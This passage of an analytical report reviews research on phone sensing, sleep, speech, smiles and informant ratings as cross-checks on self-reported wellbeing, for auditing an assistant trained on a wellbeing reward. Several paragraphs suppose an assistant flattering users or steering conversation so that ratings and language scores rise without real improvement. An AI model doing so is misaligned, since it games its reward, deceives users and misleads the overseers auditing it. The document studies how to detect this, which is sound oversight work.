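If someone normally sleeps 7 hours a night, with a standard deviation of half an hour, a week averaging 6.2 hours has a z-score of −1.6. A language model reads a table of such scores and rates how abnormal the person's sleep, activity, heart data and surroundings look. A second model learns to predict both these ratings and the person's self-reported state from the sensor data. Sleep showed the clearest difference between people with high and low negative affect.

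### Models trained on the answers they should check

Almost all such models learn from questionnaires, which makes them awkward judges of questionnaires. If a self-report S is again split into wellbeing W and everything else that shifts the answer, B, a model that learns to predict S from behavior X can at best learn

f(X) = E[W | X] + E[B | X]

A model trained to predict self-reported wellbeing from behavior estimates the average wellbeing of people who behave in a certain way, plus the average bias in their self-reports. If people who go out a lot also tend to exaggerate how happy they are, the model will overestimate their happiness.

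Testing has the same flaw, because researchers score a model by how well it reproduces the questionnaire and so count every disagreement as the model's error. If someone inflates their answer and the model correctly estimates a lower value, its measured accuracy falls. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can detect false self-reports, and disagreement alone isn't proof that a self-report is wrong.

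Such a model could still help in an audit if developers trained it on people who had never used the assistant and then left it unchanged. If the assistant learned to flatter users into higher ratings without affecting what they do, S would rise while f(X) stayed the same, and auditors could see the gap. But the gap would also open if the assistant helped users reconcile with a sister or find meaning in their work while their sleep and movement stayed the same. If developers retrained the model on answers from the assistant's users, it would predict the inflated ratings and the gap would close.

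Some models depend on self-reports even more directly because they use them as input. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (2026) evaluates predictions of how people feel at a given moment. Each person's usual level of affect, calculated from their earlier answers, accounted for a substantial part of the accuracy. A developer who used such a model as an independent check on a user's answers would partly be comparing them with the user's own earlier answers.

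Training sensing models on informant reports instead of self-reports would make the check less circular, because a friend's rating doesn't include exaggeration that appears only in the user's own reports. But the rating would still reflect anything the user has persuaded the friend to believe, and few sensing studies collect informant reports.

### Symptoms instead of satisfaction

Most sensing studies measure symptoms of depression or anxiety. A common questionnaire is the PHQ-4, which asks how often in the past two weeks the person has been bothered by four problems, such as "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". Two questions concern depression and two concern anxiety, and each pair gives a score from 0 to 6.

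The PHQ-4 measures symptoms of depression and anxiety, so it captures little of the variation among people who are doing well. Someone whose life satisfaction rises from 6 to 8 out of 10 may score 0 for depression both times. Training a sensor model to predict PHQ-4 scores would therefore not teach it to distinguish contented users from happy ones, although most users of a general-purpose assistant probably fall in that range.

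Life satisfaction, the most likely basis for a wellbeing reward, hardly appears as an outcome in this research. *StudentSense*, which followed 151 students at the University of Melbourne for 17 weeks, comes fairly close because it included two questionnaires on positive wellbeing, but its main sensor findings concern loneliness and depression. Students who spent more time at places that mattered to them, such as home and the university, reported less depression. But in the study by Ringwald and colleagues, people who spent more time at home reported more symptoms, so a developer can't assume that time at home means the same thing in both groups.

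There is more evidence on positive affect, but it is mixed. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026), 245 people with depression completed 23,812 short surveys about their feelings, interest and pleasure. Models trained on data from 195 of them beat chance on 12 of 15 questions when tested on the other 50. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing* used a stricter test than comparison with chance. It measured what phone data add once a person's usual affect is known, and found a significant improvement only for negative affect. *Low-Burden Digital Phenotyping of Affective Risk* (2026) cites an earlier study in which certain sensor measures predicted negative symptoms but not positive affect.

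If this pattern holds, phone data are better for detecting distress than for detecting that someone is doing well. They would therefore be more useful for alerting us to users whom an assistant has harmed than for checking claimed improvements, because the data may stay the same whether or not a user has become happier.

### How closely phone data match symptoms

The most thorough evidence on movement is a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 2,930 people, *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, 2024). People who traveled farther had fewer depressive symptoms, with a pooled correlation of −0.25. Normalized entropy and the variance of a person's locations each correlated with symptoms at −0.17, and time at home correlated at 0.10. Circadian movement, which is how regularly people moved about over the day, had a larger correlation of −0.36,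 but only five studies measured it and the confidence interval ran from −0.71 to 0.12.

A correlation of −0.25 is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, the one of two randomly chosen people who travels farther has the lower symptom score about 58% of the time. The equivalent figure for informant reports and self-reports was about 64%.

Publication bias may have made some of these correlations look stronger than they are. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so if journals mostly publish the striking ones, small studies will show stronger correlations on average than large ones. Terhorst tested seven features for a link between study size and result and found a link for six of them. For distance, the sign of the test suggests that small studies reported weaker correlations, the opposite of what publication bias should produce. Distance's correlation of −0.25 was also nearly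 the same across studies, so it is probably the most reliable figure in this literature. None of the 19 studies had a preregistered plan, and only four had enough participants to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably.

Counting significant results gives a much more favorable impression. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, a 2024 review, lists 24 studies that found a significant link between location data and symptoms and only three that explicitly found none. The studies Terhorst pooled had a median of 72 participants. A study of that size has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.17, so 24 significant results from 27 such studies would be very unlikely. Researchers who test a dozen features against several questionnaires will usually find something significant, which probably explains much of the high success rate.

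The link is even weaker in young people. *Passive Smartphone Sensing of Adolescents' Mental Health*, a preprint, pools 45 samples (2,939 people aged 12 to 24) and covers calls and notifications as well as location. The overall correlation was 0.12, at which phone data would rank two people's mental health correctly 54% of the time. The number of contacts didn't correlate with mental health at all. Correlations were stronger among young people who weren't students, which matters because much sensing research takes place on campuses.

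### Combining many features

A single feature might be too crude, so researchers have tried combining many. Ringwald and colleagues calculated the multiple correlation between all 27 of their variables and each of six broad groups of self-reported symptoms. This is the correlation between the symptom score and the best weighted sum of the variables. It ranged from 0.28 for unusual thoughts and perceptions to 0.42 for detachment, meaning withdrawal from other people and activities.

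These figures are higher than Terhorst's partly because the weights were fitted and tested on the same people, and 27 weights can fit a lot of noise. Even if the 27 variables were random numbers, they would be expected to explain about 5% (27/556) of the variance in scores among 557 people, which corresponds to a multiple correlation of about 0.22.

The standard correction for this lowers 0.42 to about 0.37 and 0.28 to about 0.18. It is only a rough guide here because the researchers used a more complex model that also corrects for measurement error. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers choose the weights on some participants and test them on others, but the article reports none. The confidence interval for unusual thoughts and perceptions ran from −0.19 to 0.75, so that estimate is very imprecise.

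Ringwald and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they couldn't record some of the data a phone can collect, such as which apps people used. More sensors might help, but they would also add more weights to fit, so only a test on new people could show how much of any gain was real.

In the study, people who stayed home more, walked less and went to bed later tended to have more symptoms of nearly every kind. That most markers were so unspecific may be the study's most useful finding for a cross-check. A developer could use a change in these markers to detect that something is wrong, but not to identify what. This limitation matters less for checking overall wellbeing than for a doctor choosing a treatment.

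These weak correlations still have some use when an audit covers many people. Distance traveled correlates with self-reports at 0.25. If self-reports have a validity coefficient of 0.58, as Zou and colleagues estimated for life satisfaction, and the errors are independent, then distance has a validity coefficient of 0.25/0.58, or 0.43. An audit that relied on distance would need about five times as many users as one with a perfect measure. With a self-report correlation of 0.12, it would need more than 20 times as many. A large company could include enough users in either case, but these estimates hold only if a change in a person's wellbeing changes how far they travel as much as the differences between people suggest.

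### Differences between people and changes in one person

Even if people who travel farther are less depressed on average, there are good reasons to doubt that a person feels better in the weeks she travels farther. People with a job and a car travel farther than people with neither, and are probably less depressed too. But one of them might drive more and feel worse in a week when she is visiting her father in the hospital.

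Terhorst found only three studies that followed the same people over time, and their methods differed too much for the results to be combined. One related movement to the change in symptom scores, another modeled how scores and movement changed together, and the third analyzed each participant's days as a separate series. The largest study had 290 participants and found stronger correlations within people than between them. This is encouraging for audits, but it needs to be replicated.

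Other results are less consistent, including several described in *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In one study, more time at home was associated with later depressive symptoms. In another, the link between phone use and anxiety depended on where people used their phones and changed from one study year to the next. A third found that people's phone and social media use had mostly small and nonsignificant links with their own later depression, anxiety and isolation.

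The same record can mean different things. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two students who both move less during the day, use their phones late at night and sleep in fragments. One is becoming depressed, while the other has an exam week and will soon be back to normal. To tell them apart, a model would have to consider the order of the changes, how long they last and each student's previous routine. A developer who sees only a weekly average would have to treat both students alike.

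### Why models fail on new groups

A model can predict well for one group of people and badly for the next because it has learned patterns from the first group that don't hold in the second. Suppose researchers train a model to detect depression using data from students on one campus before the COVID-19 pandemic. Few healthy students there spend more than 16 hours a day at home, so the model treats exceeding 16 hours as a sign of depression. In 2020 nearly everyone stays home, and the model classifies far more students as depressed, though the true increase may be much smaller. Differences in phones and in how researchers process the data can cause similar errors.

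Müller and colleagues found that models predicting depression from location did substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a small student sample, according to Ji and colleagues. GLOBEM contains phone and wearable data from four yearly studies of students, so researchers can systematically test how well models generalize by training them on some years and testing them on another. Models that performed well within one dataset often lost much of their accuracy on another.

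TimeSRL is a recent attempt to solve this problem. A small language model summarizes 14 days of sensor data in plain English, then predicts the person's anxiety or depression score from the summary alone. Fan and colleagues hoped that a description such as "increasingly irregular sleep" would carry over to new groups better than a threshold in minutes. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for predicting the score exactly, about 0.71 for missing by one point and 0.25 for missing by two. The score was again a self-report, so using the model to check self-reports would still be circular.

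TimeSRL's predictions for held-out years of GLOBEM data were off by an average of 1.24 points for anxiety and 1.22 for depression, on scales from 0 to 6. Simple linear regression was off by 1.35 and 1.34. The best earlier method was off by 1.28 for anxiety, only 0.04 points more than TimeSRL.

An error of 1.2 points is hard to judge because Fan and colleagues compare TimeSRL only with other models, not with guessing the same score for everyone. If 30 of 100 students scored 0, 20 scored 1, 25 scored 2, 10 scored 3, 8 scored 4, 4 scored 5 and 3 scored 6, guessing 1 for all of them would give an average error of 1.30. The real distribution may differ, but an error of around 1.2 could be only slightly better than ignoring the sensors.

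TimeSRL had its clearest advantage when models trained on the College Experience dataset, from a long-running study of students, were tested on GLOBEM, a study that used different devices. TimeSRL's average error for depression was 1.43, compared with 3.19 for ReOrder, an earlier model built to work across datasets. ReOrder's error is worse than that of guessing 3 for everyone, which can never be off by more than 3 points. A company that bought a sensor model validated on someone else's users could get results this bad without noticing, unless it checked the model against questionnaires from its own users.

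### Predicting who improved and who got worse

While all these models estimate how someone is doing at one time, Ji and colleagues tried to predict change with OAK-Mind, a system that uses language models without training them for the task. Four copies of a language model each compare two 14-day periods, at least 50 days apart, in one area: sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. Another copy assesses the four comparisons together. A final copy predicts the person's questionnaire answers, starting from their real answers at the first date. The output is a prediction of whether symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened.

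The table compares its accuracy with the best of five trained models and with always guessing "the same", the most common outcome in the training data.

| Outcome and dataset | People tested | Always guessing "the same" | Best trained model | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM | 124 | 45% | 47% | 56% |
| Depression, College Experience | 40 | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Anxiety, GLOBEM | 124 | 42% | 44% | 45% |
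| Anxiety, College Experience | 40 | 35% | 47% | 48% |

OAK-Mind's best result is 11 percentage points above the simple guess, or about 14 more people classified correctly out of 124. For anxiety in GLOBEM, the gain is about four people. Because the samples are small, an accuracy of 56% among 124 people has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and 52% among 40 people has one of about 15 points. Several of the trained models did worse than the simple guess.

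Even this modest gain may not come from the sensors. OAK-Mind is given each person's first score, which by itself helps predict the direction of change. Scores range from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), so people who start at either end can only stay the same or move toward the other. People with unusually high scores also tend to score lower the next time, because a high score is often partly due to chance. Ji and colleagues tested the system with various parts removed, but they never removed the sensor data while keeping the first score, so their results don't show how much the phone data adds.

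The target is also noisy, because the researchers counted any difference between the two scores as a change. A student whose answer to one question moved from "not at all" to "several days" was counted as getting worse. Ji and colleagues point out that such a difference needn't be clinically meaningful. Some of the errors in the table probably come from the questionnaire, and counting only larger changes might give better results. The participants were also college students with complete data for both periods, which is about as favorable a setting as a developer could expect.

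This evidence doesn't justify using a phone's data to overrule an individual user's statement that she feels better, because when the sensor model indicates that she has got worse, it is wrong about half the time.

### Recorded sleep and reported sleep

Sleep looks like the most promising marker because it affects how people feel and a watch can record it every night. Ringwald and colleagues found that people who went to bed later reported more symptoms in all six of the groups studied, but recorded sleep length had no significant association with any of them. A linear analysis could miss a real effect of sleep length if both very short and very long nights accompany low mood. Phones also measure sleep imprecisely, which weakens any correlation. Still, a developer could not have judged these participants' symptoms by counting their recorded hours of sleep.

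Asking users how they slept seems easier than recording their sleep, and their answers may well correlate more strongly with their wellbeing ratings, but the stronger correlation is hard to interpret. Suppose life satisfaction correlates at 0.10 with recorded sleep and at 0.40 with self-rated sleep. People may know things a watch doesn't record, such as whether they woke up rested. Or the gap may be another case of the halo effect, in which a woman in a gloomy mood rates her night, her job and her life all lower than she would have the day before.

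The recorded figure could be more useful as a cross-check despite its lower correlation, because the user's mood can't distort the watch's reading. But the watch and her self-report are not independent if the watch shows her a sleep score each morning and she repeats it when someone asks how she slept.

Time in bed is another poor substitute for recorded sleep. *The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor* (Bessone, Rao and colleagues, 2021) used motion sensors to measure sleep among low-income adults in Chennai, India. The participants spent about eight hours a night in bed but slept only about five and a half.

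### Trials that change sleep or activity

Correlations can't show whether more sleep or exercise would improve a person's life, because low mood also keeps people awake and indoors, but a randomized trial can. In a trial in Chennai, researchers gave some participants information, encouragement and equipment for a better night's sleep over three weeks. Their recorded sleep rose by 27 minutes a night, but the researchers detected no effect on wellbeing, productivity or thinking skills.

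Other participants took short afternoon naps at work, and their psychological wellbeing did improve. Some sleep therefore helped, but total hours were a poor guide to the benefit. The extra sleep at night came mostly from spending longer in bed, and participants' sleep was badly interrupted, so another half hour may have done little for them. Three weeks may also have been too short to show an effect, and people with quieter bedrooms might respond differently.

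The trial shows that a marker can rise without any detectable gain in wellbeing, even when the marker is a cause of wellbeing, as sleep is. If an assistant had persuaded the same people to spend longer in bed, a developer comparing self-reports with sleep records would have seen more sleep and unchanged ratings, and the ratings would have been accurate. If the assistant had also flattered them, their ratings would have risen along with their sleep, and the sleep records would have seemed to confirm an improvement in wellbeing that had not happened.

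Participants in exercise trials know that they are exercising and usually expect to feel better for it. That expectation alone can raise their self-reports, and researchers have no convincing placebo for exercise. A trial could allow for this by comparing exercise with another activity that participants expect to be equally good for them, and by collecting ratings from friends who don't know which activity each person was assigned.

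## Social contact, speech and facial expression

Phones can also record how much time people spend with others, how they talk and how often they smile. These markers seem closer to wellbeing than steps or hours of sleep, because most people feel better in good company and often show it in their voices and faces. But some of this behavior occurs while the user is talking to the assistant, so the assistant can influence it directly.

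### Ways to measure contact

The cheapest source is the phone's log of calls and messages, which shows when people were in touch and how long they talked. It leaves out meetings in person and usually messages sent through separate apps. This is a serious gap because *Why Being Social and Active Boosts Psychological Wellbeing* describes a clear boost to wellbeing from face-to-face contact but inconsistent findings for other means of communication. The gap may also help explain why the meta-analysis of adolescents' phone data found no link between mental health and the number of contacts.

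A phone can detect in-person contact by scanning for other phones over Bluetooth, and software can infer that a device nearby every evening belongs to a partner or flatmate. But this method also counts a stranger in the next seat on a train as company, and it misses a grandmother who leaves her phone in the kitchen. Neither Bluetooth nor a call log records what people say to each other.

The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), a method developed by the psychologist Matthias Mehl, measures social contact by recording about 30 seconds of sound roughly every 10 minutes throughout the day. Coders listen to the clips and note whether the wearer was alone or talking, and about what. They can't distinguish an hour spent reading beside a spouse from an hour alone, because the two sound the same. Coding is also slow, and Rajalakshmi (2023), in *Researchers examine the relationship between loneliness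 and being alone*, reports that Mehl's team was developing a smartwatch app, SocialBit, to count minutes of conversation automatically. This would save the coders' work but wouldn't record what people talked about.

A diary is the simplest way to find out whether someone wanted to be with other people. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2022), in *Choice Matters More with Others*, texted 155 Israeli students three times a day for ten days to ask whether they were alone, whether this was by choice and how they felt. In 41% of the reports they made while with others, the students said this was not by choice. The table gives the researchers' model estimates of average positive feelings in each situation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

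| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| With others | 2.88 | 2.40 |
| Alone | 2.51 | 2.35 |

The students felt slightly better alone by choice than in company they had not chosen. Their momentary life satisfaction varied much less, from 3.71 to 3.84 on a similar scale. An assistant that persuaded users to give up quiet evenings for dinners they didn't want would increase their recorded contact but might lower their mood. A diary is also a self-report, so a developer who asks users whether they wanted company still has to trust their answers.

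Time alone is also a poor guide to loneliness. Danvers and colleagues pooled EAR recordings of 426 adults from three studies, who spent about two thirds of their time alone. Rajalakshmi gives the overlap between time alone and loneliness as only 3%, though it was about 25% among people over 67. If overlap means shared variance, the correlations are about 0.17 and 0.5. A record of time alone could therefore be useful for a retired user but nearly worthless for a student.

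Loneliness also doesn't fall steadily as social contact increases. *Lonely, but not always alone* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that loneliness was high among people who spent very little time with others, but also among those in company for more than 75% of their waking hours. Lonely people may seek out company to feel less lonely, in which case more contact could be a sign of loneliness. The number of people someone knows is equally ambiguous. In *Personal Network Size and Social Accompaniment*, Goldman and Compernolle (2023) followed 343 older adults in Chicago and found that, when alone, those with larger networks felt lonelier than those with smaller ones.

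### Recording everyday conversations

The best-known EAR study combined self-reports, informant reports and recorded behavior. In 2010 Mehl and colleagues had 79 students wear the recorder for four days, which produced about 300 waking clips per person. Coders counted a conversation as small talk if people exchanged only trivial information, such as a remark about popcorn, and as substantive if they exchanged something meaningful, such as news of a divorce. The wellbeing measure averaged each student's life satisfaction with happiness ratings from the student and two or three informants. Language Log's *Eavesdropping on (un)happiness* quotes the method in detail.

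Students with higher wellbeing spent a smaller share of their conversations on small talk (a correlation of −0.33) and a larger share on substantive topics (0.28). Mehl and colleagues warned against reading their results as cause and effect, since happy people may attract deeper conversations, but many newspapers concluded that small talk makes people unhappy.

*"Eavesdropping on Happiness" Revisited* (Milek et al., 2018) did not confirm the small-talk result in a larger sample. It pooled the original students with three new groups, 486 people in all, and found no reliable link between small talk and life satisfaction. Life satisfaction was again higher among people who spent less time alone and had more substantive conversations. According to *Can excessive small talk really make us miserable?* (Young, 2018), the new groups were healthy adults, people who had recently separated from their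 partners, and women with breast cancer and their partners. Many participants were therefore going through a crisis, so the results may not apply to people who aren't.

The correlation with substantive conversation also fell, from 0.28 in the original study to 0.15 in the pooled data. This isn't surprising, because the original study had only 79 people and its estimate had a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.47. At a correlation of 0.15, if two people are chosen at random, the one who has more substantive conversations is also the more satisfied about 55% of the time. Substantive conversation thus predicts satisfaction less well than distance traveled does, and far less well than a friend's rating.

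### The same people from hour to hour

An auditor needs to know how wellbeing changes when one person's social contact changes. Sun, Harris and Vazire (2020) provide the most direct evidence in *Is Well-Being Associated With the Quantity and Quality of Social Interactions?* They asked 256 students four times a day about the preceding hour, including whether they had been with others and how happy they had felt. The students also wore the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), and 145 research assistants coded the recordings from the same hours.

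The students felt happier in hours when they were with others than in hours alone. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations when students reported whether they had been with others, and 0.45 when coders judged this from the recordings. A good mood can make people remember an hour as more sociable than it was, but that bias can't affect the recordings, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the link is real.

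The quality of conversation was much harder for outside observers to measure. The table shows how strongly happiness was related to conversational depth and self-disclosure (how much people revealed about themselves). Each figure is the difference in happiness, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the conversation measure.

| | Rated by the student | Rated by coders |
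|---|---|---|
| Depth, same person over time | 0.12 | 0.04* |
| Depth, between people | 0.37 | −0.24* |
| Self-disclosure, same person over time | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Self-disclosure, between people | 0.38 | 0.05* |

*The 95% interval includes zero.

People who described their conversations as deep also reported being happier, but coders who listened to the conversations found no such pattern. A halo effect in the self-reports could explain this, but the coders' judgments were also poor. They heard only about three minutes of each hour, and their ratings of who generally had deeper conversations had a reliability of just 0.24, where 1 would mean no random error. As strangers, they could also miss the importance of a brief remark between old friends.

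Coders and students agreed moderately about when a given student's conversation was deeper than usual (correlation 0.31). They didn't agree about which students had deeper conversations on average (correlation −0.05, or −0.33 after correction for measurement error). A measure can therefore track changes in one person without ranking different people correctly. A friend could have the opposite problem, ranking people correctly but missing changes in each of them. A developer who validated coded depth only by comparing users would have rejected it, even though it could help track changes within each user.

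Even the well-established link between company and happiness is of limited use for judging an individual's wellbeing. Whether the coders heard a student with others accounted for only about 5% of the hour-to-hour variation in that student's happiness. An assistant's effect on someone's life should show over weeks or months, and a pleasant hour with friends doesn't prove that a month with more such hours raises life satisfaction. People may also go out because they already feel good, which would produce the same correlation.

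### Words and voices

An assistant receives its users' words without a special recorder, and many users speak to it aloud. For decades psychologists have estimated emotion from text by counting words. The standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), uses lists of positive and negative emotion words to calculate how often a person uses each kind.

*The Language of Well-Being* tested whether such counts follow changes in how a person feels. The researchers recorded 185 people with the EAR and compared what they said with their own reports of positive and negative emotion, collected four times a day. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes the results for emotion words as null. In an early version of the work, *Tracking Within-Person Emotion Fluctuations through Everyday Spoken Language* (2018), Sun, Schwartz and colleagues questioned whether LIWC's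 emotion lists measure what people feel.

One reason is that a word count ignores context. Warren points out that "pretty" is on the positive list, so the program would count "pretty terrible" as partly positive. Another possibility is that people's words reveal something about their emotions that they aren't aware of and so don't report. That would make a word count more valuable as a second source, but the null results alone can't show it, because random error would produce the same lack of agreement.

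Tone of voice might reveal feelings that a person's words don't. Earlier work had used automatic methods to estimate which counties are happier and which people are generally happier. Weidman and colleagues' *(Not) Hearing Happiness* (2020) tested whether a computer could detect ordinary changes in one person's mood from audio recordings. In its three studies, with a total sample of 20,197, people repeatedly reported how happy they felt and supplied recordings. The computer largely failed to detect these changes.

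Sound can still carry some information about a conversation. Sandstrom, Tseng and colleagues (2016), in *Talking Less during Social Interactions Predicts Enjoyment*, used a phone app to collect data on 473 conversations among 36 participants, including length, volume, pitch and how often the speakers took turns. People enjoyed a conversation more when they talked less. This was a small pilot study, and enjoyment of a conversation is much narrower than wellbeing.

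Modern language models should be able to avoid the problem with "pretty terrible". They turn a passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on how the words are used together, and a second model can learn which embeddings go with which feelings. In *PNAS Nexus*, Koch, Harari and colleagues applied this method to short recordings that people made on their smartphones when prompted. They used both the words and the sound to predict the emotions the speakers reported at the time, and also tested LIWC counts and older measures of voice.

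Koch and colleagues point out that most evidence linking speech to emotion comes from laboratories and concerns emotions that people acted out or that others attributed to them. A model can accurately recognize that a speaker sounds cheerful without detecting whether she feels cheerful. For example, a shop assistant at the end of a long shift might sound delighted to every customer, however she feels. Developers who want to use an emotion-recognition model as a cross-check should therefore find out whether its published accuracy was measured against how speakers sounded to others or how they said they felt.

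Training a model on felt emotion, as Koch and colleagues did, avoids this mistake. But the model then learns to reproduce self-reports, so it has the same circularity as the sensing models.

*For Daily Well-Being, How You Use Emotion Words Matters*, by Kandala, Faraji-Rad and colleagues, studied 102 Dutch-speaking adults over 70 days and related their self-reported wellbeing to emotional granularity and emodiversity. Granularity is how finely someone distinguishes between feelings, for example by saying "disappointed" or "restless" instead of just "bad". Emodiversity is the variety of emotions a person experiences. Both might add something to a simple count of emotion words, but a chatbot that keeps suggesting more precise words for users' feelings could raise their apparent granularity within days.

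### A week of smiles

Facial expressions have shown the most striking agreement with self-reports so far. Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, analyzed 405,448 eight-second videos of 233 American adults. An app recorded the videos over one week, using the phone's front camera for up to ten minutes after each unlocking. The researchers, who work at Google, had collected the videos to validate a method of measuring heart rate. The participants knew they were being recorded but not that their smiles would be analyzed, so they had no reason to smile for the study.

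A neural network estimated the probability that each face was smiling. Poh and colleagues used the logarithm of this probability, adjusted for each person's average, as a measure of smile intensity. However, a higher estimated probability doesn't necessarily mean a broader smile. The network also didn't separate smiles of enjoyment from polite ones, though the researchers argue that people have little reason to smile politely at their own phone.

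People smiled least on Mondays and most on Sundays, with a steady rise in between except for a small drop on Thursdays. Average smiling on each day of the week correlated at 0.92 with self-reported happiness on that day in a national Gallup poll. The hourly pattern correlated at 0.80 with earlier findings from diaries.

Links with individual behavior were much smaller. Participants smiled more on days when they walked more or were exposed to more light, but the standardized coefficients were only 0.043 and 0.038. Sleep length and screen time had no significant link with smiling. Steps and light are not measures of wellbeing, so these results don't prove that smiling is a poor marker of it. A direct test would be to ask the same people how they felt each day and check whether they smiled more on days when they felt better. Poh and colleagues report no such comparison, and the Gallup figures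 came from different people.

### Why agreement between averages says little about one user

Daily averages of smiling and mood can correlate at 0.92 even if the two barely correlate in any individual. Suppose the day of the week accounts for 2% of the day-to-day variation in how much people smile and 2% of the variation in their mood, and that both follow the same weekly pattern but have nothing else in common. Smiling and mood would then correlate at 0.02 in any one person.

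Averaging the smiles of 233 people for each day of the week preserves the weekly pattern, because everyone shares it. The other 98% of the variance differs from person to person and mostly cancels out, shrinking to 98/233, or about 0.42. The weekly pattern, which was 2% of the original variance, now makes up 2/(2 + 0.42), or 83%, of the variance in the averages. If the national poll is large enough to have almost no random error, its averages will correlate with the smile averages at about √0.83, or 0.91.

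This example is invented, and smiles may well reflect an individual's mood better than they do here. But the correlation of 0.92 doesn't show whether they do. Anything that is low on Mondays and high on Sundays, such as how late people eat breakfast, would correlate with the poll in the same way. The correlation is also calculated from only seven averages. If they are treated as independent observations, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 0.99.

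The seven averages differ because of the working week, and they show only that smiling changes with it. That isn't enough to justify using the marker in an audit, even though an audit also compares averages. An assistant that helped a user end a long quarrel with her brother might improve her life without making her smile at her phone more often. A developer would need to test the marker on changes of that kind, for example by measuring smiles before and after people find work or recover from depression.

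The camera also recorded people while they were using their phones, and Poh and colleagues didn't know what was on the screen. People who use an assistant will often be looking at it when they are recorded. A funnier model would then make them smile more, even if nothing else in their day improved.

### When the evidence comes from the conversation itself

Text and voice are even more prone to this weakness, because the assistant takes part in the conversation that produces them. Suppose a user's father is seriously ill. One model asks how he is, and she writes about the hospital. Another asks her to name three good things about her day, and she mentions the weather, her lunch and a kind nurse. A program that scores her language would rate her happier with the second model, though her life is the same in both cases.

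Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Let T be the score for a user's language, W her wellbeing and A the effect of the assistant's questions and tone on what she writes. The difference between the group with the new model and the group with the old one is then

ΔT = aΔW + ΔA

where a is how strongly wellbeing affects language. Randomization can't remove ΔA, because the two groups differ precisely in which assistant they talk to.

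The assistant can influence measures of speech without flattering anyone. Users often pick up the words and tone of whoever they are talking to, so a cheerful model may receive more cheerful messages. If a developer used the user's share of the talking as a sign of enjoyment, following Sandstrom and colleagues, the assistant could improve the score just by giving longer answers. The amount of text can also mislead, because someone who makes new friends may write to the assistant less, and mostly on bad evenings.

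Agreement between a user's language and her wellbeing rating is weak evidence that the rating is accurate, because the assistant can influence both. If it has steered her toward pleasant subjects, her language and a rating she gives at the end of the conversation may both overstate her wellbeing. Slingshot runs this risk with Ash, whose reward includes cues in users' language.

Developers can reduce the problem by collecting speech outside the assistant. A separate app could ask every user the same question at a fixed time, both before and after they start using the assistant, much as Koch and colleagues prompted people to record themselves. This would stop the assistant from choosing the subject or setting the tone. But a user who answers "How was your week?" aloud is still giving a self-report, and if the assistant has persuaded her that things are going well, she will probably say so to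 the separate app too.

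## What disagreement reveals about one user and about many

Suppose a woman rates her life satisfaction 5 when she starts using an assistant and 7 two months later. Her partner rates it 6 both times, and her watch records about seven hours of sleep a night throughout. The assistant may have raised her rating without improving her life, but the same numbers have several innocent explanations.

### Five explanations for one gap

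She may be exaggerating, or she may have stopped brooding over an old mistake she never told her partner about, which is a real gain that he can't see. He may need another month to notice that she has changed. She may have given the second rating on an unusually good day. The sources may also measure different things, if her job has improved but her partner mainly sees how she is at home and her sleep was never a problem.

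Asking everyone again a few weeks later would help test two of these explanations. If she gave the second rating on a good day, her next one should fall back, and if her partner was slow to notice, his should rise. But asking again can't distinguish an exaggerated report from a private gain, because both can last for months. To tell those apart, the developer needs a source that could detect the private gain, such as a colleague who sees her at work.

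### When disagreement counts as error

Child psychologists have faced this problem for decades because parents and teachers often disagree about the same child. *Whose School Is Safe?* cites an average correlation of 0.28 between different types of informants and 0.60 between informants of the same type. In *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (2013), De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers recruit several informants because each sees something different, but then use statistical methods that treat the differences as error.

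De Los Reyes and colleagues distinguish three situations. In converging operations, the sources lead to the same conclusion. In diverging operations, they disagree because the behavior varies, for example between home and school. Researchers may treat disagreement as error only in compensating operations, where it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as an unreliable informant or questionnaires that don't match.

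One of the studies they review shows how to test for real variation in behavior. Researchers watched children interact with a parent and with an unfamiliar examiner. Children tended to misbehave with the parent if only the parent had described them as disruptive, and with the examiner if only the teacher had. Averaging the parent's and teacher's reports would have hidden this difference.

De Los Reyes and colleagues want researchers to state before the study whether they expect agreement. Those who expect it should set a threshold, for example that at least 80% of the outcome measures show a benefit. Those who expect meaningful disagreement should check that each informant is reliable and valid, that all informants answered matching questions, and that the disagreement is related to the behavior in question. If any check fails, they should look for a measurement problem. Researchers who expected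 agreement and didn't find it should not decide afterwards that the disagreement was meaningful.

Predicting beforehand which informants' ratings will rise would be valuable in an audit. Without such predictions, a developer who wants to release a model could explain away any flat informant rating by saying the user's gain was private, and a critic could attribute any gap between self-reports and informant reports to inflated self-reports. If the developer expects the model to reduce stress at work, for example, it should predict that colleagues' ratings will rise more than partners' ratings.

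According to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, such predictions are useful because they can fail. If disagreement carries information, it should correlate with independent measures of the same problem, whereas random error should not. For example, the woman's private gain might show up as fewer sick days. But exaggeration caused by an assistant isn't random and could correlate with anything else the assistant influences, so the independent measure must be one the assistant can't easily affect.

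Most of this work concerns children and compares levels rather than changes. *Carer involvement in the assessment of personal recovery* applies the framework to adults in Norwegian mental health care, where a person may behave differently at home and in the hospital.

### How large an ordinary gap is

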